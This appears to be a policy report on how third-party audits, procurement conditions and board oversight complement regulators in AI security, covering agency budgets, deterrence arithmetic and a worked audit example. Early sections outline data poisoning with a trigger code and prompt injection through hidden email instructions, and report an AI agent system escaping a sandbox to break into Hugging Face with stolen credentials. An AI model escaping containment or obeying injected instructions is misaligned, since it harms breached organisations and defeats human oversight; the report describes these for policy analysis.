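# Third-party audits, procurement rules and board oversight as complements to regulatory enforcement of AI security

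## What AI security covers and who can check it

AI security means protecting artificial intelligence systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and protecting other computer systems from AI that acts without authorisation. Public authorities enforce it by using legal powers to inspect companies, give them orders, fine them, sue them or block their products. Outside auditors, customers who attach conditions to their purchases, and a company's own board directors also check how it secures its AI, but without those powers. How much these checks add to enforcement is an open question in AI policy, partly because the systems, the checkers and the vocabulary are new.

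### Four examples

An AI company's most valuable asset is often the set of files that hold its model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. An intruder or a dishonest employee who copies these files can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An attacker can also copy a model more slowly, by asking it many questions and using the answers to build an imitation. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) lists this technique as model extraction.

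Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraudulent payments, and a criminal slips several thousand fraudulent payments into the training data, all labelled as legitimate and carrying the same odd reference code. The model learns to associate the code with legitimate payments. It may do well on the bank's ordinary tests, none of which contain the code, and then approve the criminal's payments.

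Prompt injection works on a finished model, and it matters most for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. An agent's instructions and the web pages and emails it reads are all text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions from the rest. If a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction in white type to forward every invoice to an outside address, the agent may forward them.

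In the fourth example, which is real, the AI was the intruder. In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found a break-in to part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, which gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the AI was its own. The AI had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be sealed off. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to OpenAI, the AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

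### Where security meets safety

People distinguish AI security from the related field of AI safety in different ways. Lin and colleagues separate them by intent, defining AI security as a system's resilience against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and AI safety as its capacity to avoid unintended harm.

They explain the difference with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. Noise may garble the text, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the recipient recomputes it to see whether the two match. This catches accidental errors, but not an interceptor who alters the message and computes a new checksum. To detect that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. A self-driving car may drive well and still be vulnerable to remote hacking, and a medical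 AI may keep patient data secure while giving biased advice.

In practice the two overlap. Someone who hijacks the car can crash it, and a predictable bias in a model gives an attacker something to exploit. Work on one can also set back the other, because a developer who reveals more about how a model works makes it easier to debug but may also make it easier to attack.

The Hugging Face case is hard to classify under a definition based on intent. Hugging Face suffered a break-in with the usual losses, but Boone describes an AI system that acted on its own, and OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, spoke of "misaligned model activity", a term from AI safety. The broader definition of AI security covers the case because it includes unauthorised actions by AI, whether or not anyone intended harm.

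It is also unclear whether misuse counts as a security risk. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* classes malicious use of AI under safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, does the same. It reserves "security" for protecting the AI system and the infrastructure, intellectual property and user data around it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds accountability to the traditional aims of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Readers of an "AI security audit" therefore need to find out which risks the auditor examined.

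### The organisations involved

Developers train the models. A few are frontier developers, which work at or near the highest level of capability. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Far more organisations are deployers. A hospital, bank or software firm that uses someone else's model controls the accounts, data and tools the model can reach, but usually has no say in how the developer trained it. Some companies are both, and a developer may use a powerful model internally for months without selling it.

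Public bodies that deploy AI, such as ministries, hospitals and armed forces, can influence suppliers through procurement requirements, which are conditions a supplier must meet to win or keep a contract. These conditions may concern security, safety or ethics. Private customers can set such requirements too.

Regulators hold the legal powers, and they need not be specialised AI agencies. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, relying partly on the old legal idea of public nuisance.

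Auditors include professional services firms, certification companies, security testers and non-profit research organisations. Many sell other things besides audits. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the country's AI assurance market at more than 524, but independent outside firms make up a relatively small part of it, and the government acknowledges that the quality of what the market sells is unclear. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Standards bodies write the criteria auditors apply, and accreditation bodies decide whether an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

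In board-level oversight, a company's directors supervise management, usually through a committee that receives risk and audit reports. They can ask for tests, read the results and hold executives to account for them, but they do not normally do the testing themselves.

### Insiders, customers and outsiders

Makers of ordinary products have long sorted checks by who carries them out. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, gives the current definitions. A first-party check is one that an organisation makes on itself or on what it supplies. A second-party check is made by someone with a user's interest in what is being checked, such as a purchaser. A third-party check is made by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no such interest.

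The definitions depend on who controls the check, so an internal audit that a consultant carries out under the company's direction is still a first-party check. A board's supervision is also internal, however independent-minded its directors are.

Regulators are harder to classify as first, second or third parties. ISO/IEC count regulators that implement consumer-protection law among the organisations that represent users, which makes their checks second-party. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts government in a separate category because of its regulatory role. NIST's approach is more useful for thinking about enforcement, because a regulator can compel a company to answer, while a dissatisfied customer can only take its money elsewhere.

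Independence also comes in degrees. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) asks who chooses the systems to examine, who decides the questions, and whether anyone outside can see the findings. An auditor from a wholly separate firm may still work within limits set by the auditee, the organisation under audit. Bogen places a credible and "reasonably disinterested" verifier in the middle of the scale, and at the top, people who are free to choose what they investigate and how they describe it.

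Assessors with more independence often have less access. Insiders know where the weak points are, but they have reasons to play them down. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that the company lacks. But according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessors of frontier models get the same access as any paying user. Much of the debate about AI audits is about how to give outside assessors the access that insiders have while keeping them independent.

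### Evaluating, verifying, auditing and certifying

People in the field use these words loosely, and "assessment" can mean any of them. The differences are easiest to see in an invented case. A developer announces that no single employee can copy the weights of its new model.

Evaluating the model means measuring something about it. For example, testers might plant hidden instructions on a hundred web pages, have the model read them and find that it follows the instructions on twelve. Whether twelve is too many is a separate judgement. The Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what the testers want to measure.

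Verifying a claim means establishing whether it is true. The claim about the weights isn't about the model's behavior, so talking to the model can't settle it. A verifier would go through the list of people with access, read the logs and perhaps have one employee attempt the copy. An outsider may learn little even from a successful verification if the company picked an easy claim.

A third-party audit is wider than an evaluation or the verification of a claim. An outside body checks an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. ISO/IEC require that the criteria exist before the audit starts, which stops an auditor from finding out what a company does and then declaring it sufficient. In the invented case, the auditors might evaluate the model and verify the claim, but they would also interview staff, inspect records of past incidents and ask who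 can overrule the security team. They could conclude that the weights are safe from a lone employee but exposed to an outside intruder.

An audit may lead to certification, a formal statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard, but many audits end in a report and no certificate. When a supplier makes the statement about itself, ISO/IEC (2020) calls it a "declaration". A certificate guarantees less than many buyers suppose, because the assurance it conveys "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Accreditation is a similar process in which an accreditation body examines the certifier.

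"Assurance" has two meanings. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) uses it for the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system deserves trust. Auditors more often use it for the degree of justified confidence that an audit gives its readers, which is the more helpful sense for comparing audits. Brundage and colleagues grade this confidence on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Assurance in either sense depends on agreed criteria. According to the UK guide, an evaluation done without standards provides advice rather than assurance.

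### Three views of what these checks are for

The central claim in this debate is that third-party audits, procurement requirements and board oversight add to enforcement. Auditors, customers and directors can check things that a regulator lacks the time or expertise to check, while the regulator keeps powers that they lack. Brundage and colleagues take this position on audits, which they say complement regulation and internal safety work and do not replace them. They would have private auditors do most of the examining, while governments set minimum requirements for auditors' independence and competence and penalise negligent or misleading audits. The three practices would also support one another, since public buyers would ask for audits and boards would receive the full reports, including passages too sensitive to publish. Bogen likewise expects no single kind of checker to be enough,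 and includes enforcement among the measures that must accompany the others. The position depends on meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them, and neither is fully in place for most of AI.

A rival view is that such checks are a weak substitute for a government's own experts, budgets and legal powers. On this view, relying on auditors and purchasing departments postpones the harder work of building a capable regulator, and voluntary checks fail just when a company would rather not answer. In the California lawsuit, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits, which no auditor or customer could do. But legal power alone also has limits. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information,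 blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Brundage and colleagues add that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that concentrating all oversight of AI in one institution may be unwise.

Others think the industry can police itself. They argue that developers understand their systems best, can change a test in days while a legislature needs years, and stand to lose customers if something goes badly wrong. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessment in a way that is compatible with self-regulation, though it does not argue for it. In that account, developers choose the mix of assessments that suits the model, and may bring in outsiders to confirm their own findings or to lend specialised skills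 during a busy period of testing. Critics reply that a company racing to release a product is badly placed to judge whether it is ready. Pusateri's defence of OpenAI rested partly on voluntary work the company did after the intrusion, including detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards.

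## Why regulators cannot inspect every AI system

Governments face two problems when they check how companies secure AI. Far more ordinary businesses use AI than inspectors could visit. There are few frontier developers, but assessing even one takes rare skills and a great deal of inside information. More money would ease both problems but would not eliminate them.

### Staff and budgets

The European Union has some of the broadest legal powers over advanced models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts that unit, which evaluates the most advanced models, at 36 people.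 It and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Other units promote AI in fields such as robotics and health. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million.

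The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. According to the think tank IFP, this consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration's AI plan assigns it.

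Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing. The institute itself counted around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, so the newspaper's figure may leave out most of the non-technical staff.

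American states have far fewer people for this work. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. To apply it, the governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and eight positions and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice. Both requests were still open in March, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney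 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

### How rare inspections weaken fines

The risk of a fine may be enough to influence a firm that the regulator never visits. The size of the fine needed depends on how likely an inspection is.

Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a regulator supervises 10,000 firms and employs 50 inspectors, who each complete five inspections a year. They reach 250 firms, or 2.5%. Suppose also that a firm saves $200,000 a year by skipping security work. Its expected fine is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the size of the fine, so skipping the work stops paying only when

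fine > saving ÷ chance of inspection = $200,000 ÷ 0.025 = $8 million.

Suppose every firm sends the regulator a third-party audit report, and the regulator uses the reports to identify the riskiest 1,000 firms. If all 250 inspections go to those firms, each has a 25% chance of being inspected, and the threshold falls to $800,000. The regulator's fines become ten times as effective against those firms without it hiring anyone.

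| Firms | Inspections a year | Chance of inspection | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, chosen at random | 250 | 2.5% | More than $8 million |
| 1,000 flagged firms | 250 | 25% | More than $800,000 |
| 9,000 unflagged firms, if the flagged ones get every inspection | 0 | 0% | No fine is enough |
| 1,000 flagged firms, if 50 inspections go elsewhere | 200 | 20% | More than $1 million |
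| 9,000 unflagged firms, sharing those 50 inspections | 50 | 0.56% | More than $36 million |

The calculation assumes that an inspector who visits always finds the missing security work and that a fine always follows. If inspectors find it only half the time, the thresholds double to $16 million and $1.6 million. The calculation also assumes that firms are risk-neutral, which means they care only about the average cost. A cautious company might comply under the threat of a smaller fine. A start-up with $3 million in the bank may ignore an $8 million fine because it could never pay that much.

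When every inspection goes to a flagged firm, unflagged firms face an expected fine of zero, and a firm can gain more from a clean audit report than from good security. Reserving 50 inspections for random visits restores some risk, but random visits alone would deter these firms only if the fine were very large. The regulator also depends on accurate audits, because a dangerous firm that auditors miss has less reason to behave than it did under the old system.

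### The shortage of experts

Hiring more inspectors is hard because the companies they would inspect want the same people. In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. The office also hires only EU citizens, and its appointments take several months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The UK institute hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and pays up to £145,000 for roles below senior leadership. Many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, according to The New York Times, so it relies partly on their sense of public duty.

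Private auditors need the same specialists. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes the pool of independent evaluators who can assess frontier models as even thinner than the Commission's own team. Delegating inspections to auditors may therefore move the shortage without ending it. Auditors could still help by paying specialists more than a civil service can and by sharing each one among several clients. They are likely to help more in ordinary organisations, where much of the work is checking accounts, permissions and logs, than at frontier developers.

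### Information that only the company holds

A developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and which of its agents acted in ways they weren't meant to, but outsiders often know none of this. The UK institute receives no information about how the top models are trained. The AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled for months to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at hacking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

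Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models (with access to their source code if necessary) and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but Christoph gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or refusing access. A company hiding a serious violation could therefore pay less by refusing to cooperate, provided the office didn't learn of the violation some other way.

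The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions into outside organisations, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

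Even when companies are required to answer regulators, the information still comes from the companies themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several non-profit groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check developers' claims for itself, including those about computing use and test results.

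### Systems that change between visits

An inspection shows only how a system works on the day it is inspected. In the invented example, a firm with a 2.5% yearly chance of inspection would be inspected about once every 40 years. If it updated its AI system every week, it would make about 2,000 changes between inspections. Even a flagged firm, inspected every four years on average, would make about 200.

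A deployer can change what its AI does without changing the model. Giving an agent access to the payroll system or a new source of documents may affect what it does more than a new version of the model would. The supplier can also replace the model without changing the product's name. IFP says a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so testers have to try many software setups to find out what the model can do.

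Careful testing also costs money. The UK institute has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. The more models a regulator tests on a fixed budget, the less thoroughly it can test each one.

### Divided jurisdictions and confidential files

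The AI Act splits supervision among the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. If a developer builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office supervises both, but if another company builds the chatbot, a national authority usually supervises it. Many countries are not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*. Legislators have postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, which gives national authorities more time but leaves those rules unenforced until then.

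In the United States, one incident may concern several federal agencies and many states, and much of what they learn is confidential. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers submit summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in confidence, but another state may need the same information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would avoid duplicate work, but customers, researchers and rival auditors would still not see the reports.

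### Three theories of sharing the work

Regulators of factories, food and finance faced most of these limits long before AI, and scholars have developed several theories of how regulators can supervise with help from others.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should usually begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a firm fails to cooperate. They draw this as a pyramid with persuasion at the wide base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally its loss. A firm that starts to cooperate moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, which saves inspectors' time, but firms take persuasion seriously because the regulator can go as far as revoking their licence. Ayres and Braithwaite also worry that regulators will grow too close to the firms they talk to, so they propose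 giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue.

The AI Office follows a similar sequence. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when discussions are not enough. The approach works best when the regulator deals with the same firm repeatedly and can tell whether the firm is cooperating. It is less suited to a single irreversible event, such as the theft of a model's weights.

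*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) discusses what a rule should require of a firm. A rule can require a particular technology, such as a certain type of lock, or a particular result, such as keeping pollution within a set limit. Management-based regulation instead requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. In food processing, for instance, a company identifies the steps where contamination could occur, sets limits for each and records whether it stays within them. An inspector can then read the plan and the records without examining every product.

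Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring firms to write their own plans where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where results are hard to measure. AI security often meets both conditions. A hospital's AI faces different threats from a bank's, and a year without a known break-in may be due to good protection, luck or poor detection. But a firm can write an excellent plan and ignore it, so somebody has to compare the plan with what the firm does.

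Regulators can rely on third parties to inspect AI systems. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, adds an intermediary to the usual picture of a regulator and its target. The intermediary may be an auditor, a certifier or a non-profit group, and it can supply expertise, staff, independence or public legitimacy that the regulator lacks. But it also has its own interests, and a firm that pays or befriends it may win it over, just as the firm might win over a regulator. The regulator therefore has to supervise the intermediary too. New York City's hiring-audit law and Illinois' SB 315 already use such intermediaries for AI, and pending federal bills would extend the approach.

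### California's "trust but verify"

SB 53 puts much of this theory into practice. It follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check what they say.

A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined how California should implement it. The report describes what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather that evidence while imposing some duties immediately.

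Singer and colleagues argue that early choices about implementation will shape the results of California's law for years. The state must decide which companies the law covers, how much detail their safety frameworks must contain and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. A vague framework gives a reviewer little to test, and officials could miss a serious incident among many minor reports, especially in an office that asked for two new positions to set up the reporting channels. Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" but say California, which for now relies more on trust than on verification, still needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

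The report's contributors also illustrate the competition for experts. One has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI.

### Government testing before release

Governments examine some models themselves. The UK institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the government department it belongs to, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testers recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

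In the United States, CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It later added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a wider framework for testing frontier models before release. Developers may submit a model to the government up to 30 days before its public release, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and by its own terms the order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

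Later events cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market until Anthropic strengthened their security. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a president now controls the release of frontier models without clear authority from Congress, and could use that control to favour friends or punish critics. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but calls for Congress to set the rules and courts to review the decisions.

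The administration showed a draft of the framework to AI companies on August 4 but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". In September, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity asked the president to release the framework, in a letter from ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation. The coalition concedes that national security may justify withholding some parts. But it argues that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law. The coalition has the better case on the standards and procedures. Secrecy is easier to defend for the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

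In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). While the results stay private, a bank choosing a model or an auditor planning an examination cannot use the government's findings and may have to repeat its tests.

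### The case for public capacity

Several prominent voices argue that governments need their own experts. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". IFP argues that only a dedicated public team will answer certain questions, such as whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors, because no customer will pay for the answer. Such a team can also use classified intelligence, which most private auditors never see. A government that relies on auditors still needs staff who can recognise a bad audit.

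The $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is small by government standards, about the cost of one F-35 fighter jet. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million a year.

New York's oversight of virtual currency, another new industry, is an encouraging precedent. Asrow (2026), in *Statement by DFS Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow*, told legislators that the state's financial regulator had tripled its virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. Although this is the agency's own account, it shows that a regulator can build a specialist staff within a few years.

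Britain's experience suggests that skilled public testers can be useful even without legal powers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported flaws that the companies did not publish.

Money alone would not give CAISI influence, however. Developers have no legal duty to act on its findings, it played only a small part in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and the White House removed one of its directors after four days. A law that set CAISI's duties would protect it better than a larger budget would, and auditors outside government could keep working if a later administration sidelined it anyway. A well-funded CAISI would also do little about the ordinary firms in the deterrence example.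 IFP's $84 million would pay for testing models, writing standards and briefing officials, but not for visiting the hospitals, banks and software companies that use the models.

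## How an AI security audit works in an ordinary organisation

Many organisations that government inspectors will never visit already pay private auditors to examine their computer security, which now includes AI systems. The steps are much the same whatever the standard. The organisation and the auditor agree on what to examine (the scope) and what to measure it against (the criteria). The auditor gathers evidence, records any shortfalls as findings, considers the organisation's reply and issues a report. The organisation then fixes the shortfalls, and the audit eventually goes out of date.

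Larkfield, a company invented for this example, has 300 employees and sells claims-handling software to insurers. Its newest product is an AI agent, built on another company's model, that reads emails from policyholders, looks up their policies and drafts payments for a human to approve. Several insurers want proof that the agent is secure.

### Setting the scope

Larkfield starts by giving the auditors a list of its AI systems, including each one's suppliers and the data and tools it can reach. Larkfield and the auditors then use the list to write a scope statement. A good one names the agent, the model version, the tools and the period under examination. "Larkfield's cloud platform" would be too vague, because an insurer couldn't tell whether it included the agent.

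Larkfield has a reason to keep the scope narrow. The agent is new, changes every week and is the product most likely to fail. If the company submits only its older database for audit, it can still truthfully advertise a certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs an audit firm and has an interest in thorough audits, but HITRUST, which runs its own certification scheme, describes the same problem. A professional report can cover a different service from the one the customer uses, or leave out subcontractors.

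An audit's scope can leave out important systems. The South Korean phone company SK Telecom held ISMS-P, a national security and privacy certificate similar to ISO/IEC 27001. Its certificate covered only customer-service areas such as the membership programme, according to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*. Intruders then took data on more than 23 million users from its telecom systems. The privacy regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) and told it to get the affected networks certified (MLex, 2025).

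Its rival KT had a certificate that covered some IT services but not the telecom network. Intruders copied the credentials of lost femtocells, which are small base stations for places with poor reception, and had access to the network for nearly a year. The regulator found that KT had set the devices to remain valid for ten years and had accepted connections from overseas internet addresses (PIPC, 2026). An auditor with the network in scope would have had a good chance of finding these basic access-control failures.

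Legislators can also define an audit's scope too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's audit law for AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Choosing the criteria

Larkfield can choose from several standards, and they examine different things.

ISO/IEC 27001 concerns the system an organisation uses to identify information security risks, assign responsibility, pick safeguards and check that they work. Its companion, ISO/IEC 27002, describes 93 safeguards covering organisation, people, buildings and technology. BSI (2024), a British standards and certification body, explains that a company applies those that suit its business. The company has to justify leaving out the others, and a weak justification is another way for an audit to miss a risk.

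ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI. It requires policies, objectives and processes for how the organisation develops, provides or uses AI, including for risks that ordinary computer security does not cover, such as poor training data. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it applies to the management system, so Larkfield could run an excellent process for assessing AI risks and still release an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

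SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over a service and reports on them to the company's customers. The examination always covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. Ernst & Young's SOC audit of Amazon Web Services evaluates 92 controls, according to Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*.

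AIUC-1 applies to AI agents themselves. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the agent, combined with an audit of the company's policies and controls. The standard is much younger than the others, and arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that a single small company drives it as a commercial venture. Fini, an AI vendor, advises buyers to use AIUC-1 for assurance about the agent and the older standards for the company behind it, and says most regulated buyers ask for both.

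The British government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. They include tracking the system's components, securing the supply chain, testing before release and monitoring the system's behaviour afterwards. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on the code. Both address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and prompt injection more directly than ISO/IEC 27001 does, so an auditor can use them to fill that standard's gaps.

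| Criteria | What the auditor examines | What a customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The organisation's management of information security | A certificate, typically for three years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | A certificate, with follow-up audits |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a particular service | A detailed report with the auditor's opinion |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | A certificate, with tests every quarter |
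| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | The security of an AI system from design to disposal | Depends on the audit that uses them |

Larkfield chooses ISO/IEC 42001 for the company and AIUC-1 for the agent. If it had chosen only ISO/IEC 42001, the auditors might never have attacked the agent.

### From accreditation body to certificate

An insurer that receives Larkfield's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to trust the certifier that issued it. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, vouches for the certifier, and accreditation bodies assess one another so that an insurer in one country can rely on a certificate issued in another.

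The chain works only if the insurer checks that the certifier is accredited for the relevant standard. Unaccredited firms can also issue certificates, and a certifier may be accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 but not for ISO/IEC 42001. Nobody in the chain repeats Larkfield's audit. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures and a sample of its work, which may not include Larkfield.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. These requirements add to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this new certification market needs specific competence criteria.

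In the final draft, ISO (2025) requires certifiers to define what their auditors need to know about AI methods, relevant law and the client's business. One person may not know all of this, so ISO allows a certifier to assemble a team that does. The team auditing Larkfield would have to understand both language models and insurance claims. The people who review the audit report and decide on the certificate also need suitable knowledge.

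The draft also bars a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Nor can it carry out their internal audits under another name. The auditors can point out a weakness but can't recommend a specific fix. The certifier must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

ISO bases the length of an audit partly on how many people work on the client's AI, then adjusts it for other factors. Headcount is a sensible basis for a large development department, but only 12 people built Larkfield's agent. The adjustment matters a great deal for such teams because a small team can build a dangerous agent.

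SOC 2 relies on accounting firms rather than this chain, and AIUC-1 relies on the company behind it and the auditors that company works with.

### Gathering evidence

The auditors turn the criteria into a list of controls and decide what evidence would show that each one works. Larkfield supplies policies, system settings, logs and people to interview. The auditors should export the settings and logs themselves, or watch someone do it, because a screenshot that Larkfield has chosen may show only days when the controls worked.

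Auditors rarely examine everything. Suppose the agent looked up 10,000 policies during the year, and 5% of the lookups broke Larkfield's rules. A random sample of 25 would contain no violations about 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). With a sample of 60, that chance falls to about 5%. The sample also has to come from the full log. If Larkfield's engineers first removed the lookups that broke the rules, even a huge sample would show no violations.

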